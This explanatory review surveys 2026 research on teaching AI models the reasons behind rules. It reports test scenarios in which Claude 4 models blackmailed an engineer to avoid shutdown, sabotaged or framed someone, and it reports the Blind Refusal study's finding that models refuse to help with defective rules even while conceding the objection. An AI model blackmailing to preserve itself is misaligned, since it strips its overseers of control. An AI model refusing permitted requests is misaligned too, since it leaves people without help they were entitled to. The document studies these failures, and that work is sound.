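Training on cases did better than training on detailed rules in every column, though only barely in one, and it did less damage to the models' helpfulness. Training on refusals stopped the most attacks in three columns, but those models also refused many harmless requests. The result fits McLaren's view that a rule without its cases lacks part of its meaning. The comparison doesn't test whether explaining the reasons for a rule helps, because both groups of models learned from written reasoning.

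### Adding the reasons

The best evidence on that comes from Anthropic. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train this out of Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of runs across three tests involving blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

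They first trained it on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted a very similar temptation, but the rate fell only to 15%. They then generated new examples with a prompt that encouraged the assistant to think about its ethics, and removed the prompt before training. In these examples the assistant still resisted the temptation, but it more often explained why in terms of its values. After training on them, the rate fell to about 3%.

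The actions were right in both sets of examples, so the explanations seem to have made much of the difference. But the best prompt also told the assistant to oppose deception, follow established rules and leave final decisions to people, and those instructions could have changed more than the explanations. A better test would use examples that differ only in whether the assistant cites a rule, gives the reason behind it or gives neither.

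Another experiment is more impressive because its training differed so much from the test. Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on conversations in which a *user* faced a dilemma and the assistant gave advice. The misbehavior rate fell to about 1%, using a small fraction of the training text. When they skipped the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit the constitution, the rate was 19%, so the quality of the advice mattered a great deal.

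Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs that included the characters' reasons for acting. Together, the documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on constitution documents persisted after later reinforcement learning. The researchers don't know which part of the stories helped, and think any stories about kind, ethical AIs might work. They were testing their own company's models. Also, a model that gives better explanations doesn't necessarily act for the reasons it gives.

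### When the effect disappears

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a less encouraging result. OpenAI trained a model on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose the right action, including why they avoided the alternative. The model did better on multiple-choice questions close to those documents, but on more realistic tests it did no better overall than a model trained on stories of AIs behaving badly. The experiment used different documents from Anthropic's and left out the usual safety training, so the two results don't contradict each other. Still, they suggest that adding reasons to stories isn't enough to improve a model's behavior in realistic settings.

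Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, built a setting where they could control the model's motives more closely. The model assigns crews to trading voyages in an invented world. It can follow a charter, which favors qualified crews that have had less work, or pick the cheapest crew. The researchers trained one model on 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about dispatchers who follow the charter, then on 8,192 decisions where both policies lead to the same crew. The model could not learn from those decisions which policy to adopt.

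When the policies later disagreed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Baines and colleagues then repeated the training with 164 of the decisions, or 2%, replaced by ones that chose the cheaper crew against the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it endorsed the charter about as much as before.

This is alarming for anyone who hopes that a well-written constitution will outweigh mistakes elsewhere in training, but it is also a fairly natural way to learn. A new employee who read the company's charter and then saw managers ignore it whenever following it cost money might draw the same conclusion.

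The models also complied poorly with charter clauses that they had read about but never practiced. Even when every training decision followed the charter, reading about it first raised compliance with two unpracticed clauses only from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The gains were smaller when the documents described those clauses without showing anyone applying them.

Baines and colleagues mainly tested whether models extend a set of rules, and a model that understood the charter's purpose might do better. They also ran most of their experiments only once and may not have used the companies' best methods. They mention two other 2026 studies with more positive results, by Li and colleagues and by Cho and colleagues, though the benefits in Cho's study were weaker under pressure. The results of Baines and colleagues are compatible with Anthropic's if explanations help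 mainly when the rest of the training encourages the same behavior.

### Blind refusal

A model that understands why we have rules should notice when a rule doesn't deserve to be followed. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested this with 1,290 invented requests to get around rules. Some of the rules were sound. The others came from an illegitimate authority, were unjust or absurd, had been applied unfairly, or allowed for a justified exception. One request came from a journalist under authoritarian censorship. An automated check rejected cases where a reasonable person could plausibly defend the rule.

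The 18 model configurations refused 75.4% of the requests to get around a defective rule, yet in 57.5% of cases the models discussed what was wrong with the rule. They could often state the objection, but it didn't change what they did. A model classified all the responses, so the exact figures are less certain than they look.

One defense of the models is that they have only one side's account. A tenant who complains about a discriminatory housing policy may have left something out, and OpenAI cites the models' limited information as a reason for having explicit rules. Limited information justifies caution when a mistake could hurt someone, but it is a weak excuse for refusing when little is at stake, since a friend who gives advice also hears only one side.

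The pattern may come from training models to respect the rules that apply to themselves. The most effective prompt in Kutasov's experiments told the assistant to argue loudly for changing any rule it found unjust, but to let humans make the final decision. That is sensible when an AI disagrees with its own restrictions, but much less so when the rule is a landlord's, because the tenant is also a human and has already decided. Lazar suspects that this training carries over to rules set for other people, and thinks the Model Spec probably explains why OpenAI's models refuse so indiscriminately. The study can't confirm this because it compared finished models and didn't vary their training.

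### Rules that stay closed

Developers could reduce blind refusal by telling models to reconsider every rule in light of its reasons, but a model can also reason its way around a good rule. In the blackmail tests, a typical model's reasoning included the possibility that using an engineer's affair as leverage was blackmail. The model classified this as an ethical gray area and went ahead because the stakes were high.

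Simple arithmetic shows when it is better not to let a model make exceptions to a rule. Suppose people give the model arguments for breaking the rule, and a share *p* of them are sound. Accepting a sound argument does an amount of good *B*, and accepting an unsound one does an amount of harm *C*. If the model accepts every sound argument and a share *e* of the unsound ones, a closed rule, which allows no exceptions, does better on average when (1 − *p*)*eC* > *pB*.

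Suppose one argument in a hundred is sound and the model accepts one unsound argument in a hundred. The closed rule is then better if 0.0099*C* is greater than 0.01*B*, so a wrongly granted exception only has to be about 1% worse than a wrongly denied one. With bioweapons, it could be thousands of times worse. People who want a weapon will also keep trying new arguments until one works, which raises *e*. With tobacco business plans, most requests are fine and mistakes do little harm, so the model should use its judgment.

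Closed rules work best as prohibitions. A model can obey any number of prohibitions at once by declining to act, whereas the bridge robot's duties to wait and to rescue could conflict. Prohibitions are also easier to check, since testers can try to get the model to break them.

The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that people sometimes act on their reasons more successfully by obeying a directive than by weighing the reasons themselves. If exhausted surgeons are bad at judging their own fitness, a surgeon who has been awake for thirty hours has a good reason to obey a rule requiring her to go home, even if she feels fit to operate. Anthropic's worry that Claude's values may be flawed supports hard constraints in the same way. Claude can't rule out flaws by examining its values, because a model with slightly bad values might also approve of its own.

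This justification depends on the model's judgment being less reliable than the rule, so it would no longer hold if people had good evidence that the model had become more reliable. It also doesn't make every verdict right. If helping with a forbidden request would have saved lives, the model was justified in following the rule even though its refusal lacked support.

ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* objects that explaining the limits to Claude invites a debate about them. But the surgeon can argue against the rule at a staff meeting and still obey it by not operating that night. A model could likewise admit that it has no answer to an objection and still refuse, leaving its developers to decide whether to change the rule in the next version. The hard part is training it to do this only for the few rules that need it. The models in the blind refusal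 study already concede the argument and refuse anyway, but they do this even for ordinary rules, such as a landlord's.
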